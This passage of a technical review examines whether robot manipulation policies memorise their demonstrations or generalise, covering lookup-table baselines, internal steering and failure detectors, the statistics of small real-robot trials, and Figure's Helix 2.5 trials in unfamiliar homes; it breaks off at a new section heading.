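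RL alone also does not remove shortcuts. If the cup stands to the left of the blue plate in every practice session, reaching to the left of the plate earns the full reward. Liu and colleagues varied the objects, tables and positions during practice, and suggest that the two policies performed similarly under visual changes because neither was exposed to more visual variety than the training tables provided.

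## Tracing actions to the training data and reading the network's internal states

Two policies can have the same success rate but produce their movements differently. One might compute a new movement for each position of a cup, while the other retrieves the recorded movement that fits best. Researchers have tried to tell such policies apart by comparing their outputs with the demonstrations, and by reading or altering the network's internal activity as it runs.

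### Thirty cups and a picture of a cat

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle that diffusion policies seem to need training that would normally count as overfitting. Engineers typically train a policy with over 100 million weights on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, and they continue long after its error on held-out demonstrations has begun to rise. In most of machine learning, that rise is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network is fitting the peculiarities of its examples and will do worse on new ones. But when He and colleagues stopped training at the point of lowest held-out error, the policy could not even reproduce the movements it had trained on.

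Researchers proposed that the policy memorises its training data, finding the training image most like the current one and outputting the action sequence that followed it. To test this, they used a fixed camera and a wrist camera to record a robot arm grasping a cup at 30 evenly spaced positions, leaving out a square in the middle of the workspace. They made only one recording per position so that the policy would not have several ways of grasping the same cup. They then gave the trained policy four kinds of input.

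| Test | What a policy that generalised should do |
|---|---|
| Cup between training positions | Blend the neighbouring movements |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Blend them less accurately in the middle |
| Cup moved gradually out of the fixed camera's view | Get worse with distance |
| Extra objects, new shadows, or a picture of a cat or a dog | Get worse as the images become stranger |

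In every test, the policy's output almost exactly matched one of the training recordings. When the cup stood between four training positions, the arm made the movement for one of the four. When the images were unfamiliar, the policy's output tended to match one or two particular recordings.

He and colleagues measured the match with a similarity score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})}.$$

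Here $\tau^{(r)}$ is the policy's movement, $\tau^{(1)}$ and $\tau^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest recorded movements, and $s$ is the average distance between matched points. Suppose the two recordings are 4 centimetres apart. An exact replay of the closest one scores 1. A movement halfway between them is 2 centimetres from each and scores $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$, and a movement 0.2 centimetres from the closest scores 0.95. The policy's scores stayed close to 1 with and without distractors. The score doesn't measure whether the movement was useful, so an exact replay of the wrong grasp also scores 1.

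The cat and dog images are weaker evidence than they seem, because they replaced only the fixed camera's view. The wrist camera still showed the real scene, and the cup stood at a training position, so the recorded movement for that position was the right one. A policy that had sensibly learned to rely on its wrist camera would also have produced it. The tests with the cup between training positions are more informative, because no recording contains the ideal movement for those positions.

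### Why replay can look like flexible skill

If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should perform about as well. He et al. built one, called the Action Lookup Table.

1. An image encoder, a network that turns images into a short list of numbers, produces a code for each recorded moment from the two camera images and the gripper's position. Training pulls together the codes of two altered copies of the same moment and pushes apart the codes of different moments.
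2. The system stores each code with a note of which demonstration it came from and when.
3. In use, the system encodes the current moment, finds the most similar stored code and outputs the movement that followed it.

On the real robot, the table and the diffusion policy both succeeded in every in-distribution rollout. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes. A cruder table that compared raw pixels succeeded in only 63.3% of rollouts, so the choice of similarity measure affects performance.

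These policies output a short sequence of actions, take new images and then choose again, so they look less rigid than playback of one whole recording would. Suppose the recordings put the cup on a grid with 5-centimetre spacing. A cup placed anywhere inside the grid is at most about 3.5 centimetres from a recorded position, so the first retrieved sequence brings the gripper close to it. The wrist camera now shows the cup slightly to the left. If some recording contains a similar view, the next sequence moves the gripper left. When someone nudges the cup, another lookup produces a movement that looks like a deliberate correction. The arm can join segments from several recordings into a path that nobody demonstrated, as long as each new view has a close match in the data.

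The experiment covered a single task and used one recording per position, the condition that most favours replay. With many recordings of each position, the policy would have had variation to average over. He and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their results extend to larger datasets, and their toy experiment suggests how the results might change. They trained diffusion models to generate points on a star-shaped outline. With 20 training points, a large network produced only those 20 points, but with 100,000 it filled in the whole outline. On other shapes, even a network with few training points bridged short gaps between them and failed only across long ones. Memorisation in this sense depends on how densely the data covers the space, and the 30 cup positions covered the table sparsely.

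### A lookup table takes the standard test

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, applied the same idea to LIBERO. Their table holds about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations. Instead of a single match, it finds the $k$ most similar moments, each from a different demonstration, and averages the movements that followed them:

$$\pi(q) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, a_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto e^{-d(q,i)/\tau}.$$

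Here $q$ is the current situation, $a_i$ the action sequence that followed stored moment $i$, and $d$ the distance between the two situations. $\tau$ sets how much more weight closer matches get. With $\tau = 1$ and two matches at distances 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The distance combines image features from a ready-made encoder with the instruction, joint positions, elapsed time and recent observations. No network in the system learns from robot data.

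Grachev and colleagues compared this lookup table with nine publicly released VLAs on the original tasks and on 420 of the altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus. The table below gives success rates in per cent for the lookup table and five of the VLAs, including X-VLA, which has about one billion parameters.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| Lookup table | 91.7 | 82.4 |
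| X-VLA | 94.5 | 64.5 |
| π0 | 71.9 | 42.9 |
| SmolVLA | 82.2 | 27.9 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6 | 25.7 |

The lookup table beat seven of the nine VLAs on the altered tasks, and its score fell less than any of theirs. A system that only retrieves and averages recordings can therefore score high on LIBERO, and even on LIBERO-Plus. Because the table's actions all come from recordings, the result also counts against memorised actions as the cause of the brittleness. Much of the trained networks' weakness probably lies in how they match an altered image to a familiar one. The size of the gap depends on which model versions are compared. The version of π0 used here scored over 20 percentage points lower on the original tasks than the one Fei and colleagues tested.

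When Grachev and colleagues replayed only the single nearest moment, success on the original tasks fell to 78.6%, compared with about 89% to 93% when the table averaged between 4 and 32 moments. Blending recordings is a modest form of interpolation, and it seems to help on LIBERO, although He and colleagues found almost no interpolation in their cup experiment.

Grachev and colleagues also compared the VLAs' outputs with the recorded demonstrations. For all eight VLAs in this comparison, the outputs were typically closer to some recording of the same task than a new demonstration was. Retrieval would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary learning, because a network that has learned a task well averages out the variations between demonstrators, which brings it closer to the recordings than another demonstration would be. The comparison also used the original LIBERO tasks, where the correct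 movement is always close to a recorded one.

Other researchers have begun to build controllers on retrieval. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as the fact that a robot's recent history may not match any recording. Its method reconstructs that history as a weighted mixture of retrieved recordings, then uses the same weights to combine what happened next in each. Researchers still disagree about how much recall accounts for the successes of models with far larger training sets, such as π0.7.

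Grachev and colleagues also replaced the ready-made image features in a simpler version of the table with features from inside each VLA. With features from the fine-tuned π0-FAST, the table succeeded in 74.0% of the altered tasks, while the complete π0-FAST model succeeded in 25.7%. The network's internal activity therefore contained information that would have supported much better actions, but the part that outputs actions did not fully use it.

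### Concepts that change how the arm moves

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for concepts inside OpenVLA and the π0 models. At each layer of a transformer, a component called the feed-forward block adds up a set of fixed vectors $w_i$, with weights $f_i(x)$ that depend on the input:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

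A language model converts vectors of this kind into probabilities over words, so researchers can list the most probable words for each $w_i$. In the vision-language model on which π0 is built, for example, the top words for one vector include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Häon and colleagues examined ten vectors per layer and found recognisable themes about as often after robot training as before.

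A theme can survive even if the arm doesn't depend on it, so Häon and colleagues tested for dependence by steering the policy. They fixed the weights of a chosen group of vectors during a rollout and watched for a change in behaviour. In simulation, the gripper moved 28% further on average when they activated vectors associated with "fast" rather than "slow".

They then fine-tuned π0-FAST for a real arm, using recordings of movements that varied in height and speed, although the instructions mentioned neither. Activating the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, and activating the "slow" vectors produced the slowest predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors had little effect, perhaps because the model's normal movement was already high and fast by its own standard. Random vectors also had little effect, and adding the descriptive word to the instruction had less effect than steering.

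Each condition had only ten rollouts, and the speed comparison used predicted movements that were not carried out. Still, the experiments support a causal link between a concept the model learned from text and how the arm moves. This link concerns the manner of a movement, whereas the tests of understanding mostly concern its target.

### Replaying one task inside another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's internal activity while it performed one task. They then started a second task in a different scene and, step by step, overwrote the activity in chosen layers with the recording. The network still received the new scene's images and instruction.

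Grant and colleagues overwrote two layers near the end of π0.5's action expert. Excluding near-ties, the arm's movement matched the first task more closely than the second 99.6% of the time. The arm completed the second task in only 2.6% of rollouts. Random activity of the same strength did not have this effect. The method steered other models less reliably, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia.

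The team repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical arm. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl and the transplanted activity came from stacking blocks, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 trials. The reverse transplant worked in 18 of 26. They then moved the object used in the recorded task 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on air or picked up whichever block was there.

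Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they fail when objects move. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Even a policy that locates the cup perfectly has to convert that location into a movement at some stage. Overwriting the network's activity after that stage with a recording will send the arm to the old location, however well the policy locates the cup. Without the overwriting, the same policy went to the displaced object, so it passed the first test of understanding at that distance. When a policy does reach for an empty spot, as in the tests with a missing bottle, the error may arise earlier, where the network derives a location from the image and the instruction.

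Grant and colleagues mostly confirmed the earlier results about instructions. A linear probe could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of every VLA they tested with over 99% accuracy, but removing the instruction generally did less harm where the scene identified the task. The models differed widely, however. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96.0% of LIBERO-Object rollouts, π0.5 completed 31.6% and SmolVLA completed none. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 rollouts.

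The internal record of the goal can still control the arm. In four of the five VLAs, Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and restored the choice of goal by editing the activity at the positions where the instruction would have been. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not restore it. They also describe work by Swann and colleagues, who steered which object π0.5 picked on a real robot under an empty instruction. A lack of goals inside these networks therefore doesn't explain the results on instructions.

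### Looking for single features

A sparse autoencoder gives a finer-grained view of a model's internal activity. It is a second network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and matched features to 79 concepts about motion, objects and space.

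Deleting a single feature often changed nothing, perhaps because several features carry the same concept. The share of harmless deletions ranged from 28% to 92%. But at most layers of π0.5's action expert, 40% or more of the deletions lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. At almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA, fewer than 10% of deletions did that much damage.

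Deleting a feature may make a policy fail even if the feature does not represent the concept in its label. An autoencoder's reconstruction can also lose information the policy needs, even when it scores well. For π0.5, one type of autoencoder averaged activity over the whole action sequence and captured more than 95% of the variation in that averaged activity. When the researchers put its output back into the policy, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

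Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured how changes in wording affect the action-producing parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction, for example by using a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or naming an object absent from the scene. To test whether activity at a given layer influences the action, they used a technique called patching, estimating how far restoring that layer's original activity would bring the output back towards the demonstrated action.

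In GR00T N1.7, swapping directions in the instruction had some of the largest effects on the action but barely altered the overall pattern of internal activity. The size of an internal change therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on the action. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym such as "the container" for an object that was present, although a policy that checked the instruction against the scene should respond very differently to the two.

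Wulff and Cangelosi compared every output with the original demonstration and ran no rollouts, so they showed that wording influences the action but not that it changes the action correctly. Most of their results also rely on a fast approximation to patching. The approximation agreed closely with the exact method in GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09), where the two methods gave opposite directions for the effect of swapping "left" and "right". Claims about which layers of π0.5 process language therefore need the exact method.

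### Predicting failure from distance

If policies work best near their training data, distance from that data might predict failure. The Action Lookup Table flags a situation as out-of-distribution when even the best match falls below a similarity threshold, and the robot can then switch to a safe fallback.

Setting the threshold is difficult. He et al. tested one version of the table on seven altered scenes with the cup in a familiar position. A threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven. At 0.75, two were flagged, and the table retrieved the correct movement in the other five. The 0.9 threshold would therefore have stopped the robot in five scenes it could have handled.

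Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used distance to predict success rates under new conditions before anyone set those conditions up. They trained two diffusion policies on more than 3,000 grasping demonstrations, and each succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions. It was hard to guess which changes would harm the policies. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres lowered one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

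Their method starts with ordinary images from the beginning of a rollout. An image-generating model edits them to show, for example, blue lighting or a laptop on the table. The method then measures how far each edited image is from the training images in terms of the policy's internal features. It sets the threshold so that the share of normal images it flags equals the normal failure rate, here 35%. The predicted success rate under a new condition $f$ is

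$$R_f \approx 1 - \alpha_f,$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited images beyond the threshold. If 80 out of 100 edited images exceed it, the prediction is 20%.

Across twelve conditions and more than 500 real trials, the predictions missed the measured success rates by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7. With about 20 trials per condition, the measured rates could easily be off by 10 points. Majumdar and colleagues also collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst, and further training made it two to seven times as successful in those conditions.

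All of this involved a familiar task in new surroundings. The method also examines only the first moment of a rollout, so it can't detect a grasp that goes wrong halfway through. An edited image also wouldn't show that an object has become heavier. An unusual image does not always lead to failure, which Majumdar and colleagues call an "anomaly-to-failure gap".

### Learning what failure looks like

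*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a detector on examples of failure. The researchers ran OpenVLA and two π0 models on several tasks, labelled each rollout as a success or a failure, and recorded the activity of the network's last layer throughout. They then trained the detector, a small network, to turn this activity into a failure score that updates during the rollout. They hoped that failures on different tasks would produce similar activity in the policy, and held some tasks out of the detector's training to test this.

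The figures below are ROC-AUC values averaged over four combinations of model and benchmark in simulation. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simpler network | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| *SAFE*, network with memory | 82.3 | 77.0 |
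| Distance to stored successes and failures | 81.3 | 73.9 |

The simpler network scored about 73% to 85% on new tasks. Measures based on the probabilities that the policy assigned to its own actions averaged only 54% to 62%, so a policy's apparent confidence was a poor guide to whether it would succeed. Comparing the current activity with stored successes and failures did nearly as well as the trained detector on familiar tasks, and better in some settings.

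A ROC-AUC of 78% is well above chance but modest for a robot that works unsupervised. Such a detector might catch 70% of failures while raising a false alarm in 30% of successful rollouts. If the robot fails in 10 of 100 attempts, that means 7 correct alarms and 27 false ones. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures. The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of earlier successful rollouts to limit the rate of false alarms. This guarantee holds only if new rollouts resemble the earlier ones, which they may not on a new task, and it doesn't limit missed failures.

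### Why the arm carries on

In one example from *SAFE*, OpenVLA misses its grasp but moves on to the placing step as if it held the object. The detector raises an alarm based on OpenVLA's internal activity, so that activity contains information about the failure even though the robot does not correct for it.

A simplified case shows how both can be true. Let $h$ be a list of two numbers inside the policy, where $h_1$ encodes the gripper's position and $h_2$ is high when the gripper is empty. Suppose the next action depends on $h$ only through a matrix $A = (1 \;\; 0)$, so that

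$$\text{action} = A h = h_1, \qquad \text{failure score} = w^\top h = h_2, \qquad w = (0,1).$$

Since $Aw = 0$, changing $h_2$ can shift the failure score by any amount without changing the action, so the detector can be perfect even if the policy does not use the information.

Behaviour cloning does little to teach the network to connect a failed grasp with stopping or trying again, because successful demonstrations contain no examples of either response. An image of an empty gripper still differs from an image of a full one, and an image encoder may preserve the difference simply because it preserves much of what is in the image. Researchers supply the labels "success" and "failure" to the detector after the policy has been trained.

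To show that a policy uses the trace, an experimenter would have to change the trace and observe the arm. For example, they could insert the activity that normally accompanies a missed grasp into a rollout in which the grasp succeeded, at a layer early enough to affect the choice of action. A policy that used the information might open its gripper and try again. The *SAFE* experiments only read the activity. The closest intervention that Grant and colleagues describe is by Miao and colleagues, who shifted the activity at one layer towards the pattern found in successful rollouts and raised the success rates of three VLAs. This suggests that the networks contain information that could improve their behaviour but influences it too little by default.

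An engineer can also add the missing connection from outside the policy, by making the robot stop whenever the detector's score crosses the threshold. The robot as a whole could then pass the fourth test of understanding on the failures the detector catches, although without the stop its policy would still carry an empty gripper to the basket.

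## Trials on real robots, from laboratories to unfamiliar homes

Simulators only approximate how cloth folds and how objects slip. Trials on physical robots avoid this problem, but they are slow. Each trial can take minutes, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. Many published results are based on only ten or twenty trials.

### How much ten rollouts can show

Suppose a robot puts the cup in the basket in 9 of 10 rollouts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, meaning the rate it would reach over endless rollouts in the same conditions, runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of nine or more successes would be

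$$10p^9(1-p) + p^{10},$$

which equals 2.5% when $p = 0.555$. The chance of nine or fewer is $1-p^{10}$, which equals 2.5% when $p = 0.997$. Rates outside these limits would make the result very surprising. With 45 successes in 50 rollouts, the interval narrows to about 78% to 97%. A robot that fails all ten rollouts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

Comparing two policies takes even more data. In the *APT* trials described earlier, one policy picked up a grape in 9 of 10 attempts and π0.5 did so in 5 of 10. If the policies were equally good and the 14 successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap at least this wide would appear about 14% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 60%, a team needs nearly 400 rollouts per policy. At two minutes per rollout, testing both policies would take about 26 hours.

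Selecting the best result makes small samples more misleading. If a team trains five versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 70%, and runs each version ten times, the chance that at least one succeeds nine or more times is about 55%. A team that publishes only its best result will therefore often report 90% or more for a policy that works 70% of the time. Choosing which version to report before the trials begin prevents this.

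The people running the trials can also bias the result without meaning to, because they set out the objects, decide when a stuck robot has failed and judge whether a crooked towel counts as folded. Blind comparisons reduce this bias by hiding which policy is in control. Changing daylight can also bias the result if one policy runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Randomising the order of the trials, or alternating between the policies, spreads such changes over both.

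### Four policies on the same two arms

Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared ACT with three VLAs on a two-armed robot. The VLAs were π0, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that produces actions by diffusion. The robot had to wipe a dish with a sponge, put a sponge in a covered pot, unzip a laptop bag and fold a pair of shorts twice. The team recorded 200 demonstrations of folding and 100 of each of the other tasks. They planned 50 trials for each combination of policy, task and condition. They alternated between policies and used the same random starting arrangements for each.

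The table gives average success rates over the four tasks, in per cent.

| Policy | Familiar conditions | Objects moved | New objects in random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| ACT | 48.3 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| RDT-1B | 13.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The comparison between π0 and ACT is the most informative, because the team trained both of them separately on each task, with the same demonstrations. Under familiar conditions, π0 wiped the dish in 87% of trials and ACT in 86%. When the objects were moved, π0 succeeded in 85% of trials and ACT in 36%. With new objects, π0 succeeded in 81% and ACT in 12%. Policies that perform almost equally well in-distribution can differ greatly outside it. Pretraining is the most likely reason, although π0 is also a much larger network with a different design.

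These results seem to conflict with the LIBERO-PRO tests, where π0 succeeded in only 7.5% of rollouts after the target had moved, but the setups differ. Zhang and colleagues varied the positions of the objects while recording, so a random place on the table was probably close to one in the demonstrations. LIBERO's demonstrations barely vary the positions, and some LIBERO-PRO tests also swap the target with another object. Fine-tuning π0 on a hundred demonstrations does not by itself stop it from handling new positions, but it may do so if the objects start in the same places every time.

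The success rates don't show that π0 was slower with unfamiliar dishes. In successful trials, it took an average of 15 seconds to wipe a familiar dish and 34 seconds to wipe an unfamiliar one.

The results for OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B are harder to interpret. The team trained each model on all the tasks together, so the models had to distinguish the tasks as well as perform them, and they rarely succeeded even under familiar conditions. Their success rates hardly changed between moved objects and new objects. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger object understanding, but a success rate of 6.5% cannot fall much further. When the objects had moved, the two models still brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, then failed because of small misalignments, sometimes of less than a centimetre.

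The researchers also recorded grippers releasing objects too early or too late, and long movements drifting off course, particularly when something blocked a camera's view. In one trial, the robot was told to put the sponge in the pot but began the dish-wiping routine. Both tasks involve picking up the sponge, so the scene may have triggered the wrong one.

No policy could fold the shorts after training on 100 demonstrations. With 200, π0 succeeded in 52% of trials under familiar conditions, while the other policies still failed every time. The benefit of extra demonstrations in a familiar place may level off only after a policy has learned the movement.

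With 50 trials, every success rate must be a multiple of 2%, but many of the published rates are odd numbers, such as 87% and 85%, so the actual number of trials is uncertain. This hardly affects the comparison between π0 and ACT with moved objects, but differences of a few points in this study are weak evidence.

### Harder tasks and blind scoring

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, set harder tasks and used stricter scoring. Their benchmark has 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones, six for each of three two-armed robots. They argue that earlier physical benchmarks, such as RoboArena, are hard to reproduce when equipment and scene-resetting procedures differ between sites. Their rig fixes the positions of the arms, cameras and lamps. Before each trial, an evaluator overlays a picture of the required layout on the live camera image and adjusts the objects until the two match.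 Three evaluators then score each trial independently under a double-blind protocol.

Chen and colleagues trained ten policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested each policy on real robot arms ten times per task, for a total of 180 trials per policy. π0.5 did best, with 23 successes (12.8%). All 100 of the policies' combined attempts to plug in a charger failed. Expert human operators controlling the same arms succeeded every time, so the hardware did not cause the failures.

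In simulation, the best of 30 policies, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, succeeded in 8.8% of trials, compared with 76.0% for human experts using virtual-reality controls. The table shows six of the policies evaluated on both tests. The middle columns show scores from the 12 simulated tasks that measure generalisation. These scores run from 0 to 100 and include credit for completing part of a task.

| Policy | Success in simulation (%) | Score in standard scenes | Score in randomised scenes | Success on real robots (%) |
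|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.9 | 20.9 | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| X-VLA | 6.5 | 17.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| π0 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 7.2 |

The standard scenes resemble the training data, so the policies' low scores there are in-distribution failures. Most of these failures show that the policies have not acquired the skill, rather than that they have it without understanding it. X-VLA and π0.5 both score around 95% or more on LIBERO, which suggests that its tasks are easy.

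The policies' scores, already low, fall much further under external shift. The randomised scenes vary the background, lighting and objects, and add up to 25 extra objects to the table as clutter. π0.5 lost 72% of its score, and most of the other policies lost more. Spatial Forcing, a version of π0.5 with extra training in three-dimensional spatial relations, lost 67% and had the highest score in randomised scenes, at 7.0. The demonstrations for these tasks were not randomised in this way, and to compensate, Chen and colleagues supplied only 100 recordings of simple pick-and-place movements in varied scenes. As with LIBERO, the decline reflects both the models and their narrow training data.

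Eight simulated tasks require familiar skills for goals absent from the training data, so they are a version of the recombination test. π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 1.7%, while human experts reached 79.8%. On the longer tasks, a policy that often fails at individual steps would fail even if it chose the right combination of skills. But one task only requires the robot to pick up an object, and grasping is common in the training data.

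Even 180 trials do not clearly separate the leading policies. Their 95% intervals for success on real robots overlap, at about 9% to 18% for π0.5 and about 4% to 12% for InternVLA-A1, which had 13 successes. Each policy had 11 of its successes on the same two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright, so the ranking depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. InternVLA-A1 came second on real robots although 16 policies outscored it in simulation. However, the simulated and physical tasks do not correspond, so this difference does not measure how well skills transfer from simulation to real robots.

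Chen and colleagues trained the policies themselves, with only one training run per physical robot for each policy, so a model's own developers might get better results. The study is still a useful counterweight to company demonstrations, because the people who designed and scored the tests had not built most of the policies.

### π0.5 and the data behind it

Physical Intelligence designed π0.5 to control wheeled robots with arms in homes that were not in its training data. About 400 hours of the data came from the robots used in the company's experiments. The rest included recordings of fixed robots in many other homes, recordings of other kinds of robot from the original π0 training data, and images and text from the web.

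To find out what each source contributed, Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model without it. The table shows how often the robot followed the instruction and how often it succeeded, in per cent.

| Training data | Following, in-distribution | Success, in-distribution | Following, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 |
| Without web data | 86 | 82 | 80 |
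| Without the original π0 data from other robots | 74 | 67 | 67 |
| Without fixed robots in other homes | 66 | 57 | 33 |

Removing the web data made no difference to instruction-following in-distribution but lowered it by 14 percentage points out-of-distribution. The web data probably helps the model connect words with things that its robot data doesn't cover, since none of it shows how to move an arm. Removing the recordings from other homes did the most harm, even though the robots in those recordings, unlike the test robots, could not drive around. This fits the finding that recording in varied places helps more than making more recordings in the same places. But each removal also made the dataset smaller, so these comparisons do not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

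The full model's rate of 94% on out-of-distribution instructions supports the earlier suggestion that narrow fine-tuning contributes to π0.5's weakness on changed requests in LIBERO-PRO. Comparing figures within the company's own table is more reliable than comparing them with another laboratory's.

### Thirty homes and three chores

The largest published test in unfamiliar homes comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026, it announced results for its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

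Figure trained the model on Index, its own collection of videos of human behaviour, then fine-tuned it for each chore on data from other places. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the safeguards that the company reported. For each chore, Figure used one fixed version of the policy in all 30 homes and did not use results from the trials to choose it. Evaluators scored the trials blind. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole chore without a safety intervention. A control policy had the same architecture and fine-tuning data but no pretraining on Index.

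The counts below come from the company's chart, as copied in PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026).

| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
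| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall rate without pretraining as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.

If all 420 trials with the pretrained model were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 61%. But trials in the same home share a floor, a bed and a layout, so their outcomes are probably correlated. A standard correction treats $n$ trials as equivalent to

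$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $m$ is the number of trials per home and $\rho$ the correlation between outcomes in the same home. With 14 trials per home and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the 420 trials would carry as much information as about 183 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 49% to 64%. The gap between 8% and 56% is far too large for this to explain.

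A sixfold increase in whole-task success can come from a smaller change in reliability at each step. Suppose a chore has $k$ items and the robot handles each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then completes the chore with probability $q^k$. For 14 toys, a success rate of 40% corresponds to $q \approx 0.94$ and a rate of 5% to $q \approx 0.81$. For four towels, 62% corresponds to $q \approx 0.89$ and 9% to $q \approx 0.54$. On these assumptions, the robot is more reliable with each toy than with each towel, although it completes the toy chore less often than the towel chore. The control policy would have handled most toys correctly, so its near-total failure at the whole chore does not mean it lacked the skill.

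Because only the pretraining differed, the experiment is good evidence that pretraining on Index caused the improvement, but it does not show which property of Index was responsible. The dataset's variety may have mattered, since Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments per 1,000 hours. The quantity of data could also explain the gain, as could recordings of people doing these same chores. Figure reports that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of the dataset, but that could still be many hours of video. The company says it receives 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. If the dataset contained only one day's uploads at that rate, 1.9% of it would be over 800 hours.

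The evidence that the objects were new is similarly limited. Figure used an AI model, with human review, to check that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the fine-tuning data. According to PyTorchKR and Infobae, this check did not cover Index, whose videos could include the same mass-produced towel. The comparison policy also started from random weights rather than from a pretrained vision-language model, so the experiment does not show how much better Index is than ordinary VLA pretraining.

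Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a policy based on its previous model, Helix 02, which did start from a pretrained vision-language model. The older policy had learned one of the chores from data recorded in the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate on that chore in the 30 unfamiliar homes, with half as much fine-tuning data. The two models differ in other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of Index either.

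In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount. The models' error in predicting actions on held-out data fell so regularly that the company could forecast the largest model's error from those of the smaller ones. This does not establish that eight times as much video would produce a correspondingly higher success rate in homes, because earlier experiments on causal confusion and diffusion policies showed that lower held-out error can accompany worse behaviour.

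The trials mainly address the first test of understanding, whether the robot follows an object's actual position. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels without fixing their positions, so a robot that returned to remembered places would have been very unlikely to fill the basket. Figure also describes the robot stepping back to reposition itself and walking round a bed to correct a bad fold. These corrections relate to the fourth test, registering that something is going wrong, but the company describes them only qualitatively. Each policy performed a single chore, so the trials did not test whether changing the instruction would change what the robot did.

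Gulf News notes that these are company figures without independent peer review, and that a household robot would need to succeed almost every time. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is under 1% takes about 300 independent trials in a row without a failure, because a robot that never fails in $n$ trials has a true failure rate below about $3/n$ at that confidence level. Helix 2.5 failed in 183 of 420 trials. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

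### The sweet potato and the air fryer

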